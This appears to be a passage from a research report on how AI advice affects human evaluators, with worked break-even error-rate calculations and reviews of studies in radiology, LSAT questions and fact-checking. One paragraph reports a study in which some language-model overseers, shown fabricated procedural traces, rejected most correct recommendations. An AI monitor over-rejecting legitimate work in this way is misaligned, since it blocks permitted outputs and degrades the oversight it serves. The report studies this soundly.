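In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, experience made hardly any difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. They may have resisted the bad advice better, or they may just have been better at grading those mammograms. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it included only five very experienced radiologists.

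Long experience does not make people immune to the AI's mistakes. The readers who lost 32 points on missed cancers had a median of 14 years in practice, though Hall notes that they had used AI very little. Morey and colleagues argue that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. In one trial in Sánchez's review, wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

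The type of explanation made a clear difference to accuracy only when the AI's advice was correct. In the chest X-ray experiment, some physicians saw boxes on the image, while others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. With correct advice, accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with examples. With incorrect advice, it was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with examples, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians with boxes also spent less time on the advice, about 19 seconds against 23, whether it was right or wrong. The boxes may therefore have made the advice quicker to accept without making it easier to check.

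Bernstein and colleagues found that radiologists missed 33.0% of the cancers the supposed AI had called normal when it gave only a verdict, but 20.7% when it also drew boxes around suspicious regions. The X-rays showing these missed cancers had no boxes, because the AI drew them only when it reported something abnormal. The researchers suggest that boxes saved effort on the other X-rays and left the radiologists more attention for these. Practice could also explain the difference, since the session with boxes always came last.

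The same experiment also tested whether keeping the AI's results on file affected the radiologists' decisions. In one session the radiologists heard that the results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would not. Both sessions used verdicts without boxes. The rate of unnecessary follow-up after a false alarm was 86.0% when the results stayed on file and 80.5% when they did not. The rate of missed cancers was also higher when the results stayed on file (33.0% against 26.7%), but that difference could be due to chance. Disagreeing with an AI is riskier for a doctor if a lawyer could later find a record of it.

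Among the nurses and nursing students, adding notes on the relevant data to the AI's prediction barely changed the results. Notes shown without a prediction helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, but less than the prediction did.

Step-by-step reasoning looked more promising in the study by Spitzer and colleagues. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group. Those who saw only its diagnosis were 5 points more accurate than the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. But GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't, so the radiologists who saw reasoning also got better advice. The advantage of reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation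 were equally right, or equally wrong, in every format.

*Fool Me Once* (2024), a study of explanations in medical imaging, found that accurate explanations attached to a wrong AI answer made people more likely to agree with it. Inaccurate explanations attached to a right answer also hurt performance. People did better with explanations when the answer and the explanation were both right or both wrong. Better explanations may therefore not expose an AI's mistakes, because an AI can describe an image accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion.

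### How far the losses apply in practice

Much of this evidence comes from studies that used invented advice instead of a real AI system's output. Bernstein and colleagues, Dratsch and colleagues and the chest X-ray experiment all did this. Inventing the advice lets researchers choose which cases the AI gets wrong, but those errors may not resemble a real product's mistakes. The mammography study by Taib and colleagues is an important exception, though it tested only one vendor's software.

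In most of these experiments, the AI was also wrong far more often than a useful product would be. Its error rate was 47% in the study by Taib and colleagues, 30% in the main part of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment and 25% in the chest X-ray experiment. Readers who notice frequent mistakes may become more sceptical than they would be at work, so the experiments could understate the loss. Bernstein and colleagues used a more realistic error rate of 13%, but half of their patients had cancer, a far higher share than among patients X-rayed on an ordinary day.

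Participants in all these studies knew that they were in a study and that their mistakes would not harm patients. Some people take more care when researchers are watching, while others take less when nothing is at stake, so it is unclear which way this biases the results. Bernstein and colleagues list the lack of real consequences as their most important limitation, particularly for the comparison between keeping and deleting the AI's results.

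Some measured losses are also much smaller than 32 points. In the electrocardiogram and endoscopy studies discussed earlier, accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong fell by 4 to 10 points, though those figures may be underestimates. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and cannot establish how large or lasting the effect is. The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that wrong advice can lead even experienced clinicians to answer incorrectly on a large share of the cases they would otherwise have gotten right.

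Overall accuracy doesn't show how radiologists perform when the AI is wrong. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI. They looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, which the researchers interpret as a more efficient search. The search is more efficient if the AI has marked the right place, but a cancer the AI has missed is in the area that radiologists now look at less.

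The strongest evidence for AI-assisted reading has the same limitation. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial showed these benefits in ordinary care, and small laboratory studies do not overturn them.

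They are still compatible with a large loss when the AI is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI misses one cancer in ten and that readers using it do 32 points worse on those cancers. If they also do 11 points better on the other nine in ten, overall sensitivity rises by 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 32, or 6.7 points. The Swedish trial found the same improvement, but its overall figure alone cannot show whether readers did 32 points worse on the cancers the AI missed or no worse at all.

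## Break-even error rates

Whether an assistant is worth using depends on how often it is wrong. The change in headline accuracy, (1 − e)G − eL, is positive as long as (1 − e)G is larger than eL. Solving for e gives the *upper break-even rate*:

upper break-even rate = G / (G + L).

If the assistant's error rate is higher than the upper break-even rate, evaluators do better without it. In the invented example of 1,000 cases, help raised accuracy from 80% to 95% where the assistant was right and lowered it from 60% to 30% where it was wrong. The gain (G) is 15 points and the loss (L) is 30, so the upper break-even rate is 15/(15 + 30), or one third. The rate depends only on the ratio of G to L, so a gain of 1.5 points and a loss of 3 would give the same rate, although help would then change accuracy much less.

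The formula assumes that G and L stay the same as e changes, but they may change if people check a reliable assistant less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, found a similar effect in AI reviewers. When 30% of drafts were wrong, a reviewer told that the error rate was 3% checked less and let more errors through. A break-even rate is therefore most trustworthy when close to the error rate at which researchers measured G and L.

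### When the assistant does better alone

Another option is to let the assistant decide with no evaluator at all. Its accuracy is then 1 − e. Adding an evaluator helps when the evaluator gets a case right that the assistant got wrong, and hurts when the evaluator overturns a right answer. The evaluator therefore adds value only if

e × assisted accuracy where the assistant is wrong > (1 − e) × assisted error rate where it is right.

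The two sides are equal at the *lower break-even rate*. If A is assisted accuracy where the assistant is right and B is assisted accuracy where it is wrong,

lower break-even rate = (1 − A) / (1 − A + B).

In the example, the break-even error rate is 5/(5 + 30), or about 14%. The assistant was wrong on 10% of cases, which is below that rate, so it would have done better alone. Evaluators corrected 30 of its 100 errors but changed 45 of its 900 right answers to wrong ones, so their accuracy was 88.5%, compared with the assistant's 90%. They were still 10.5 points more accurate than they had been without assistance.

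| Assistant's error rate | Assistant alone | Assisted evaluator | Unassisted evaluator | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 91.8% | 79% | Assistant alone |
| 10% | 90% | 88.5% | 78% | Assistant alone |
| 20% | 80% | 82% | 76% | Assisted evaluator |
| 30% | 70% | 75.5% | 74% | Assisted evaluator |
| 40% | 60% | 69% | 72% | Unassisted evaluator |

The assisted evaluator is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone only at error rates between 14% and 33%. Campagner and colleagues call this result *synergy*.

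Some assistants have no such middle range, because their lower rate is above their upper one. Combining the two formulas shows that a middle range exists exactly when assistance removes a larger share of the evaluators' mistakes where the assistant is right than of their correct judgments where the assistant is wrong. In the example, assistance removes 15 of 20 points of mistakes (75%) and 30 of 60 points of correct judgments (50%), so there is a middle range.

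The same calculation is possible for some of the real results described earlier. The figures below are approximate because they come from rounded accuracies.

| | Gain | Loss | Lower break-even rate | Upper break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG readers with a simulated AI (Campagner and colleagues) | 12 points | 4 points | 37% | 75% |
| Committees helped by Gemini (Shi and colleagues) | 11 points | 14 points | 34% | 44% |
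| Committees choosing among Sonnet's answers (Shi and colleagues) | 7 points | 16 points | 45% | 31% |

No error rate would make the committees using Sonnet's answers the most accurate option. Sonnet alone would be more accurate than either kind of committee if its error rate were below about 39%, and the unassisted committees would be the most accurate above that. Sonnet was wrong on about 35% of items, so it did slightly better alone. Gemini was wrong on about 36%, just inside the range where the committees using its answers would be the most accurate, but they beat it by less than a percentage point. These figures are limited by the study's lack of random assignment. The ECG readers' upper rate is probably too high, because their loss is based on first answers and may be an underestimate.

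Improving the AI doesn't necessarily bring a team into the middle range. Based on their seven clinical studies, Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which an AI that is much more accurate than the clinicians also makes them less likely to catch the errors it still makes.

### Giving missed errors more weight

Removing the evaluator gives the highest accuracy in the example. But removing the evaluator makes little sense if the assistant is also the model under review, because all its mistakes would then pass. Overall accuracy gives the same weight to passing a mistake as to wrongly rejecting a good answer.

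Suppose instead that a mistake on a case where the assistant is wrong costs k times as much as a mistake where it is right. Assistance then reduces the total cost only if (1 − e)G is larger than k × e × L, so

upper break-even rate = G / (G + kL).

With k = 10, each error an evaluator catches offsets ten spoiled answers. The example's upper rate therefore falls from 33% to 15/(15 + 300), or about 5%, and the lower rate falls from 14% to under 2%. At the example's 10% error rate, this reverses the ranking of the three options.

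| 1,000 cases, assistant wrong on 100 | Mistakes where the assistant is right | Mistakes where the assistant is wrong | Total mistakes | Cost with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Assisted evaluator | 45 | 70 | 115 | 745 |
| Unassisted evaluator | 180 | 40 | 220 | 580 |

Assisted and unassisted evaluators do equally well here if a missed assistant error is 4.5 times as bad as an ordinary mistake (k = 4.5). If it is worse than that, unassisted evaluators do better, even though they make almost twice as many mistakes.

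The value of k depends on what happens after a mistake, so researchers can't calculate it from accuracy data alone. A single k may also be too crude. In the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, readers with AI did worse on cancers the AI missed but better on its false alarms. When results differ like this, it is better to calculate the gain or loss for each kind of error separately and give each its own weight.

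Assistance may also save time, which accuracy doesn't measure. *Counting the Bandages* calculates how quickly a mistake must be fixed for the time saved to be worthwhile. It uses data from an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. With GPT-4, they were right 70.6% of the time and took 30.9 minutes. GPT-4 therefore saved 6.8 minutes per attempt but led to 13.9 more wrong answers per 100 attempts, which works out to about 49 minutes saved for each extra wrong answer. Using it was worthwhile only if someone could later catch and undo a wrong answer in less time than that. Consultants who also received an overview of prompting took only 26.2 minutes but were right just 60.0% of the time, which gives a similar break-even of about 47 minutes.

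### An example from used-car prices

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* provides real figures for most of these calculations. In this online experiment, 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had assessed each listing once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both together. The researchers chose listings so that its overall verdict was right exactly 75% of the time.

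One group saw only the overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with a written explanation for each of the three verdicts. Since there were only two possible answers, participants could be correct only by following right advice or overriding wrong advice.

| | Overall verdict only | All three verdicts, explained |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
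| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Accuracy on all listings | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| AI alone | 75% | 75% |

Each accuracy figure is the average of the two rates above it, weighted by how often the AI was right or wrong. For the fuller display, 0.75 × 77.4 + 0.25 × 35.4 gives 66.9%. The extra information raised accuracy by about five points, but people would still have done eight points better by accepting every verdict. They corrected the AI on 8.9% of all listings and overturned a right verdict on 17.0%. The fuller display also had the lower break-even rate, about 39%, so the AI would have had to be wrong on more than 39% of listings, rather than 25%, before people's judgment improved on it.

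Plotting the rate of overriding wrong advice (vertical axis) against the rate of following right advice (horizontal axis) shows where the five points came from. For an AI that is right three times as often as it is wrong, one more point of following raises accuracy as much as three more points of overriding, so lines of equal accuracy have a slope of −3. If people agreed with the AI more often, whether or not it was right, they would move along a slope of −1. The move from the plain display to the fuller one had a slope of −0.88, close to what would happen if people agreed more often without getting any better at telling right advice from wrong.

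More agreement was enough to raise accuracy because the AI was usually right. The slope of an equal-accuracy line is −(1 − e)/e, where e is the AI's error rate. At a 10% error rate, a display could therefore lower the rate at which people override wrong verdicts by nearly nine points for each point it adds to the rate at which they follow right ones, and still raise accuracy. Weighting missed errors more heavily flattens the line. In the car experiment, the fuller display stops being better once a missed AI error counts as about 3.4 times as bad as overturning a right verdict.

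A further comparison supports this reading. The researchers set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether its photograph and specification verdicts agreed or conflicted, so agreement did not make it more likely to be right. Yet when people could see that the verdicts agreed, they followed right advice more often (80.0% against 70.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0% against 37.5%). Seeing that the verdicts conflicted made almost no difference.

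Every group received advice, so the experiment cannot provide an upper break-even rate. The evidence that overriding fell is also weaker than the evidence that following rose, because the differences across all four conditions in how people handled wrong advice could be due to chance.

### The 70% rule of thumb

Researchers have looked for a single minimum reliability that any automated aid should meet. Wickens and Dixon (2007) put it at about 70% and concluded that less reliable aids could be worse than none. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, give a range of 70–75%, which in this report's terms is an upper break-even rate of 25–30%.

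Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance from 16 studies. They scored each by whether the aid made a statistically significant difference and in which direction, then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

A stricter version of the analysis gave a much less certain result. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, wanted a minimum standard for software that warns US air traffic controllers of aircraft conflicts. They dropped studies without a proper unaided comparison and measured the size of each effect instead of only its significance. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the crossover was at 65%, with a confidence interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that aids did harm. Both came from one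 research group using very similar tasks, and without them the data would have contained no crossover.

More data would make the average more precise, but it wouldn't produce a threshold that applied everywhere, because G/(G + L) varies with the people and the task. One reason is that good evaluators have less to gain and more to lose. Berger and colleagues write team accuracy in terms of the person's own accuracy, p, and how often they adopt advice that contradicts them. If people are equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong, and keep any answer the AI agrees with, then

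G = (1 − p) × rate of adopting right advice

L = p × rate of adopting wrong advice.

Across their datasets these rates averaged 34% and 20%. That gives an upper break-even error rate of 63% for people who are right 50% of the time on their own, 42% for those who are right 70% of the time, and 16% for those who are right 90% of the time. People who are right 90% of the time should therefore want an aid that is at least 84% reliable, even though all three groups respond to contradictory advice in the same way.

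Whether an AI helps also depends on whether it has evidence the evaluator lacks. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI that each have some of the clues to a yes-or-no question. The person combines the evidence from both but may not realise that they are counting shared clues twice. A person who is right 76% of the time alone might give full weight to an AI that is right 69% of the time. By the model's formula, the pair would be right 81% of the time if all the AI's clues were new to the person, but only 75% of the time, slightly less than the person alone, if the person already had them all.

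*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds a related boundary. In its model, an AI always helps a person who already has less than half of the AI's evidence. If the overlap is larger, a weak AI can leave the person worse off than they would be without it.

The boundaries also depend on how much people trust the AI. Kong and colleagues applied their model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised accuracy by 21 points, yet people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight they should have. GPT-4o would have done better alone, while Llama was on the border between doing better alone and doing better with a person. More trust would have added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama.

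Two aids with the same reliability can also differ in their mix of misses and false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots do a flight-control task while an alarm warned them of conflicts with nearby aircraft. The alarm was 75% reliable in both experiments. In one it missed conflicts as often as it raised false alarms, and in the other it raised four false alarms for every miss. Pilots detected conflicts more accurately and did better on the flight-control task with the second alarm, although they were less inclined to act on its warnings.

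An AI's confidence can help people decide when to follow it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) derives a formula for the accuracy people reach with an AI if they make the best possible use of its confidence. Suppose the evaluator alone is right 70% of the time. With an AI that is right 75% of the time but is only slightly more confident when right than when wrong, the pair reaches about 76%. With an AI that is right 70% of the time but whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones well, the pair reaches about 81%. (A randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 60% of the time for the first AI and 85% of the time for the second.) An experiment in which 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common also found that the less accurate AI could be the better assistant.

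### From two groups of cases to a curve

An AI's error rate varies with the confidence it reports. If its probabilities are accurate, its verdicts are wrong 10% of the time when it is 90% sure and 40% of the time when it is 60% sure. Evaluators might do well to leave the 90% cases to the AI and judge the 60% cases themselves.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) measures V(x), the share of cases people judge correctly when the AI tells them a statement has probability x of being true. An AI deciding alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Wherever V(x) is below that figure, people do worse than if they had accepted the AI's verdict.

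To estimate the curve, the researchers had 1,501 people check 30 factual statements each, with GPT-4o's probability on screen and a web search available. When the AI was completely unsure (x = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time. They did worse than the AI when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69. At those thresholds the AI's verdicts are wrong 33% and 31% of the time, so they serve the same purpose as the lower break-even rate. The best policy was to let people decide when x was between the thresholds and let the AI decide otherwise.

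The two-group calculation is a simplified version of this one. At each value of x, V(x) is a weighted average of people's accuracy when the AI's verdict is right and their accuracy when it is wrong, just as headline accuracy is for the whole set of cases. On the curve, both accuracies can change with the AI's confidence, while the simpler calculation uses one figure for each.

The method also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. A stated 70% must have the same effect whether it describes one case or is an average over cases at 50% and 90%. The researchers tested this assumption by predicting the accuracy of five policies and then trying the policies on new participants.

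| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People judge everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People judge everything and see one of three confidence levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
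| People judge everything without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were off by at most 1.6 points. The largest miss was for people working without the AI's probability, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements the AI is confident about are also somewhat easier for people, which the assumption leaves out. The table also shows that people were valuable on cases where the AI was uncertain, but telling them the AI's probability on those cases added almost nothing.

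Researchers can use the curve to estimate the effect of a better AI without running a new experiment. Agarwal and colleagues kept V(x) fixed and replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search. On a sample of 5,000 statements, the AI's accuracy rose from 73.3% to 86.4%, and the predicted accuracy of people who judge every statement with its help rose from 74.1% to 83.0%. People improved slightly on GPT-4o's answers, but they would make the newer model's answers worse by more than three points. The best policy would still send them 13.9% of the statements, for an overall gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone. This projection assumes that people would respond to a stated probability, such as 90%, in the same way whichever model gave it.

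The best policy by this measure accepts the AI's verdict whenever x is above 0.69, so it misses every AI error in cases at x = 0.7, where 30% of the verdicts are wrong. Giving missed errors more weight would send more cases to people. Researchers can't calculate how many more from V(x) alone, because it combines people's accuracy when the AI is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. They would have to estimate a separate curve for each.

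## Whether following a usually correct assistant is a mistake

An evaluator who follows wrong advice may still have made a sensible choice. This is the most serious objection to judging people by how they do when the assistant is wrong. It has three premises:

1. The assistant is right more often than the evaluator.
2. The evaluator cannot tell which of the assistant's answers are wrong.
3. The aim is to get as many cases right as possible.

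If all three are true, the evaluator should follow the assistant every time, and the errors that get through are worth accepting. Philosophers call a version of this the track-record argument, which Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski made about human authorities. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) explains that the argument rules out compromise because, if an authority reliably outperforms you, mixing your own reasons with its verdict can only lower your accuracy.

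In the invented example of 1,000 cases, suppose each case has two possible answers. The assistant is right on 900 cases and the unassisted evaluators on 780. They disagree on 240 cases, of which the assistant is right on 180 and the evaluators on 60. Evaluators who follow the assistant in a random share f of these disagreements will be right on (78 + 12f)% of all cases. Following it half the time gives 84%, and following it always gives 90%.

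### Is the assistant more accurate?

An AI assistant is often more accurate than the person overseeing it, because people built it to be. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that the people whose imperfections an AI is meant to overcome end up overseeing it. But the size and direction of the difference in accuracy vary between tasks. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, the AI judged 87% of hotel reviews correctly, compared with 51% for unaided people. With book reviews, people were more accurate than the AI, at 88% compared with 84%.

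An assistant can also be better on average but worse on a recognisable group of cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people judged 122 items on which the AI had low confidence. The AI was wrong on 76 of them (62%), so its overall record was a poor reason to follow it on those items. People who saw its answers still adopted wrong ones more often than not.

### Can evaluators tell which answers are wrong?

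Evaluators need fairly good evidence that the assistant is wrong, though not certainty, to improve on it. In the example, the assistant is right in three disagreements for every one it gets wrong. Overriding it therefore improves accuracy only if evaluators override wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they override right ones. The assisted evaluators in the example override 50% of the wrong answers they disagree with and 25% of the right ones. That ratio of two is better than guessing but still too low, which is why the example's 10% error rate is below its lower break-even rate.

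Real evaluators often fall short in the same way. Across Berger and colleagues' datasets, people disagreed with a correct AI in 21% of cases and with an incorrect one in 13%. To do better than accepting every recommendation, they needed to keep their own answer about 1.6 times as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. They kept it only 1.2 times as often (80% versus 66%). On these averages, accepting every recommendation would have made them about three percentage points more accurate.

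*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) gives similar evidence from people trying to spot deepfake videos. The AI's predictions captured about 65% of the value of the available information, while people's decisions captured about 15% without the AI's help and 30% with it. The people and the AI appeared to use different clues, so people had something to add, but they lost more of the value in the AI's predictions than they added.

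People do much better when they can check the answer itself. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI asked whether a maze has a way through. If it only answers yes, a person has to trust it or solve the maze, but if it also draws the path, the person can quickly see whether the path is valid. An invalid path is a reason not to trust the answer, although the maze may still have a way through.

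Fok and Weld compiled 29 experimental results on AI explanations. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people also did better than either alone when shown the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. Such a neat split is suspect because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, but it is plausible that explanations help when people can use them to check the answer.

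Evaluators may also have useful evidence but focus on the wrong part of it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined teams answering questions with AI help. The AI was more likely to be right when its answer showed coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question, but people responded more to surface features such as quotations. Even so, AI misled the teams on only 1.7% of the questions they had first answered correctly. That figure rose above 10% when two AIs gave the same wrong answer.

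### Judging the outcome or the policy

The objection also depends on what it means to rely on an assistant appropriately. Fok and Weld distinguish two standards. Under the *outcome-graded* standard, following the assistant is appropriate if its answer turns out to be right and inappropriate otherwise. Under the *strategy-graded* standard, following it is appropriate if the evaluator could expect the assistant to do better than they would, given what they knew at the time.

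They prefer the second. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. Someone unsure of the answer should follow the AI, but under the outcome-graded standard this counts as a mistake on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. The standard can also grade identical decisions differently. If two loan applicants look exactly alike and only one later defaults, the same advice about both is graded as correct for one applicant and as a mistake for the other.

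This is a good criticism of blaming individuals, but conditional accuracy is still informative, because the loss is the same whether or not the evaluators behaved reasonably. The strategy-graded standard also depends on what information evaluators could have used. An evaluator who considers only the assistant's past record can at best match the assistant, as Fok and Weld point out. One who also considers the case in front of them may do better, as when an experienced photographer overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow.

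Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turn the strategy-graded standard into a measurement in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They start from a puzzle in earlier research. When people with AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. But when researchers count outcomes, they often find that most mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which the researchers call relying on the AI too much.

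They solve this by separating how often people follow the AI from how well people choose when to follow it. They imagine a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the details of the case, and picks one of the two answers. Comparing real people with this ideal gives four quantities, shown here for the running example. The figures assume that evaluators keep any answer the AI agrees with, and that the details of each case reveal which answer is right.

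| Quantity | Accuracy in the example |
|---|---|
| Baseline: always use the more accurate of the two, here the assistant | 90% |
| Benchmark: make the best choice in every disagreement | 96% |
| Best choices possible while following the assistant as often as the evaluators did (165 of 240 disagreements) | 94.5% |
| What the evaluators achieved | 88.5% |

Of the shortfall from 96%, 1.5 points are *reliance loss*, which comes from following the assistant at the wrong overall rate. Here the evaluators followed it slightly too rarely, since it was right in 180 disagreements. The other 6 points are *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Telling these evaluators to trust the assistant less would increase the reliance loss and would not directly reduce the discrimination loss.

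The benchmark's validity depends on the assumption about what the cases reveal. If nothing in them shows who is right, the best achievable accuracy is 90%, and the evaluators should have followed the assistant in all 240 disagreements. Guo and colleagues mainly used the generous assumption but reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

They reanalysed three published experiments. In one by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the people's answers, so the objection is strong there. In one by Bansal and colleagues on logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT), people and the AI were about equally accurate. People followed the AI somewhat too often, and Bansal and colleagues had suspected that over-reliance was why explanations didn't help. But the reanalysis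 found that over-reliance lowered performance very little, and that nearly all the shortfall was discrimination loss.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's followed the AI at a better rate (a lower reliance loss) but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it (a higher discrimination loss).

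### More discriminating or only more sceptical

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether changes to an AI's advice could help people choose when to rely on it. They randomly assigned 400 people to ordinary advice from GPT-4o or to one of three altered versions. One added a reminder to verify the information, another highlighted words the model had generated with low confidence, and the third gave reasoning for an answer without stating the answer. Participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, both before and after seeing the advice.

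The LSAT advice was right half the time. The table covers answers where the participant's first choice differed from the advice.

| LSAT advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

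The reminder produced the only statistically significant improvement in the ratio among 12 comparisons across the two tasks. Bo and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing, so this may be a chance result. They suspect that people would learn to ignore a reminder they saw every day. No version improved the ratio for the bean estimates. Leaving the final calculation to participants made them less likely to move towards advice, whether it was helpful (67% against 91%) or harmful (57% against 85%).

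General scepticism looks better in an experiment where half the advice is wrong than it would with a good assistant. Highlighting reduced how often participants followed wrong advice by 18 points and how often they followed right advice by 14. In the running example, the same changes would prevent about 11 wrong answers and cause about 25 others. On the LSAT questions, participants' confidence rose more after bad decisions about whether to follow the advice than after good ones, so it was no guide to whether they had decided well.

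AI reviewers can become sceptical in the same unhelpful way. In *How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. The evidence of the error was always visible, and the models caught at least 99% of errors on average, which left almost no room for improvement. Adding a detailed account of how the recommending AI had supposedly checked its work made some models reject more correct recommendations, which a count of errors caught would not show. The most affected model rejected 96% of correct recommendations, up from 58%, while two Claude models hardly changed.

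Another reason people follow wrong advice is that checking takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model someone who earns a reward for a right answer, pays a penalty for a wrong one and bears a cost for working out the answer. That person does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

chance the AI is right ≥ chance the person is right − effort cost / (reward + penalty).

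With a reward of 6, a penalty of 4 and an effort cost of 1, the last term is 0.1. A person who would be right 85% of the time should therefore accept an answer that is only 75% likely to be right. This choice is rational for the person, who knows the odds, but the organisation that employs them and wants the most accurate answer gets one that is less likely to be right.

Holstein and colleagues proposed paying a bonus for right answers that people work out themselves. They tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted images. One group earned 6p per right answer. A second earned 3p, plus a 3p bonus if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned 3p, plus a 6p bonus for solving the image themselves, but the bonus applied only to images where the AI had low confidence.

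| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer outright. The bonus on every image also encouraged people to claim they were solving an image and then submit the AI's answer. The targeted bonus looks better, with gains of 0.09 standard deviations overall and 0.25 on images where people had an advantage. These gains are highly significant in the paper's weighted tests, but with 60 people per group they could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that pay improves people's choices, though it is good evidence that pay changes how often they defer.

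### Labels and vetoes

The objection is fairly strong so far, because evaluators are often less accurate than the assistant and poor at spotting its errors, and nobody has a reliable way to make them better. The objection's weakest premise is that evaluators should aim to get as many cases right as possible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for evidence of risk or problematic behaviour. An overseer who always agrees with the AI won't detect any, however accurate the AI is.

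If the evaluator in the running example always follows the assistant, the evaluator's approval adds no information, and an approved answer still has a 10% chance of being wrong. That chance is 7.6% (70 of 925 cases) when assisted evaluators agree with the assistant, and 5.3% (40 of 760) when unassisted evaluators independently reach the same answer.

When an unassisted evaluator disagrees with the assistant, the chance that the assistant is wrong rises from 10% to 25%. That isn't enough to justify overruling it if the aim is accuracy, but it may well justify a second look. Evaluators who "cannot tell" which answers are wrong, in the sense that they can't identify any particular answer as probably wrong, may still be able to tell which answers are more suspicious than most.

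Which error figure matters depends on how the evaluator's judgment is used. If the evaluator supplies labels, for example to measure a model's accuracy, the main concern is how many labels are wrong. Assistance nearly halves that share in the example, from 22% to 11.5%. The exception is when the labels train the same model that gave the advice. With assistance, 70 of the 115 wrong labels repeat the assistant's mistakes, compared with 40 of 220 without it. Training on them could reinforce those mistakes, whereas errors in different directions may partly cancel out.

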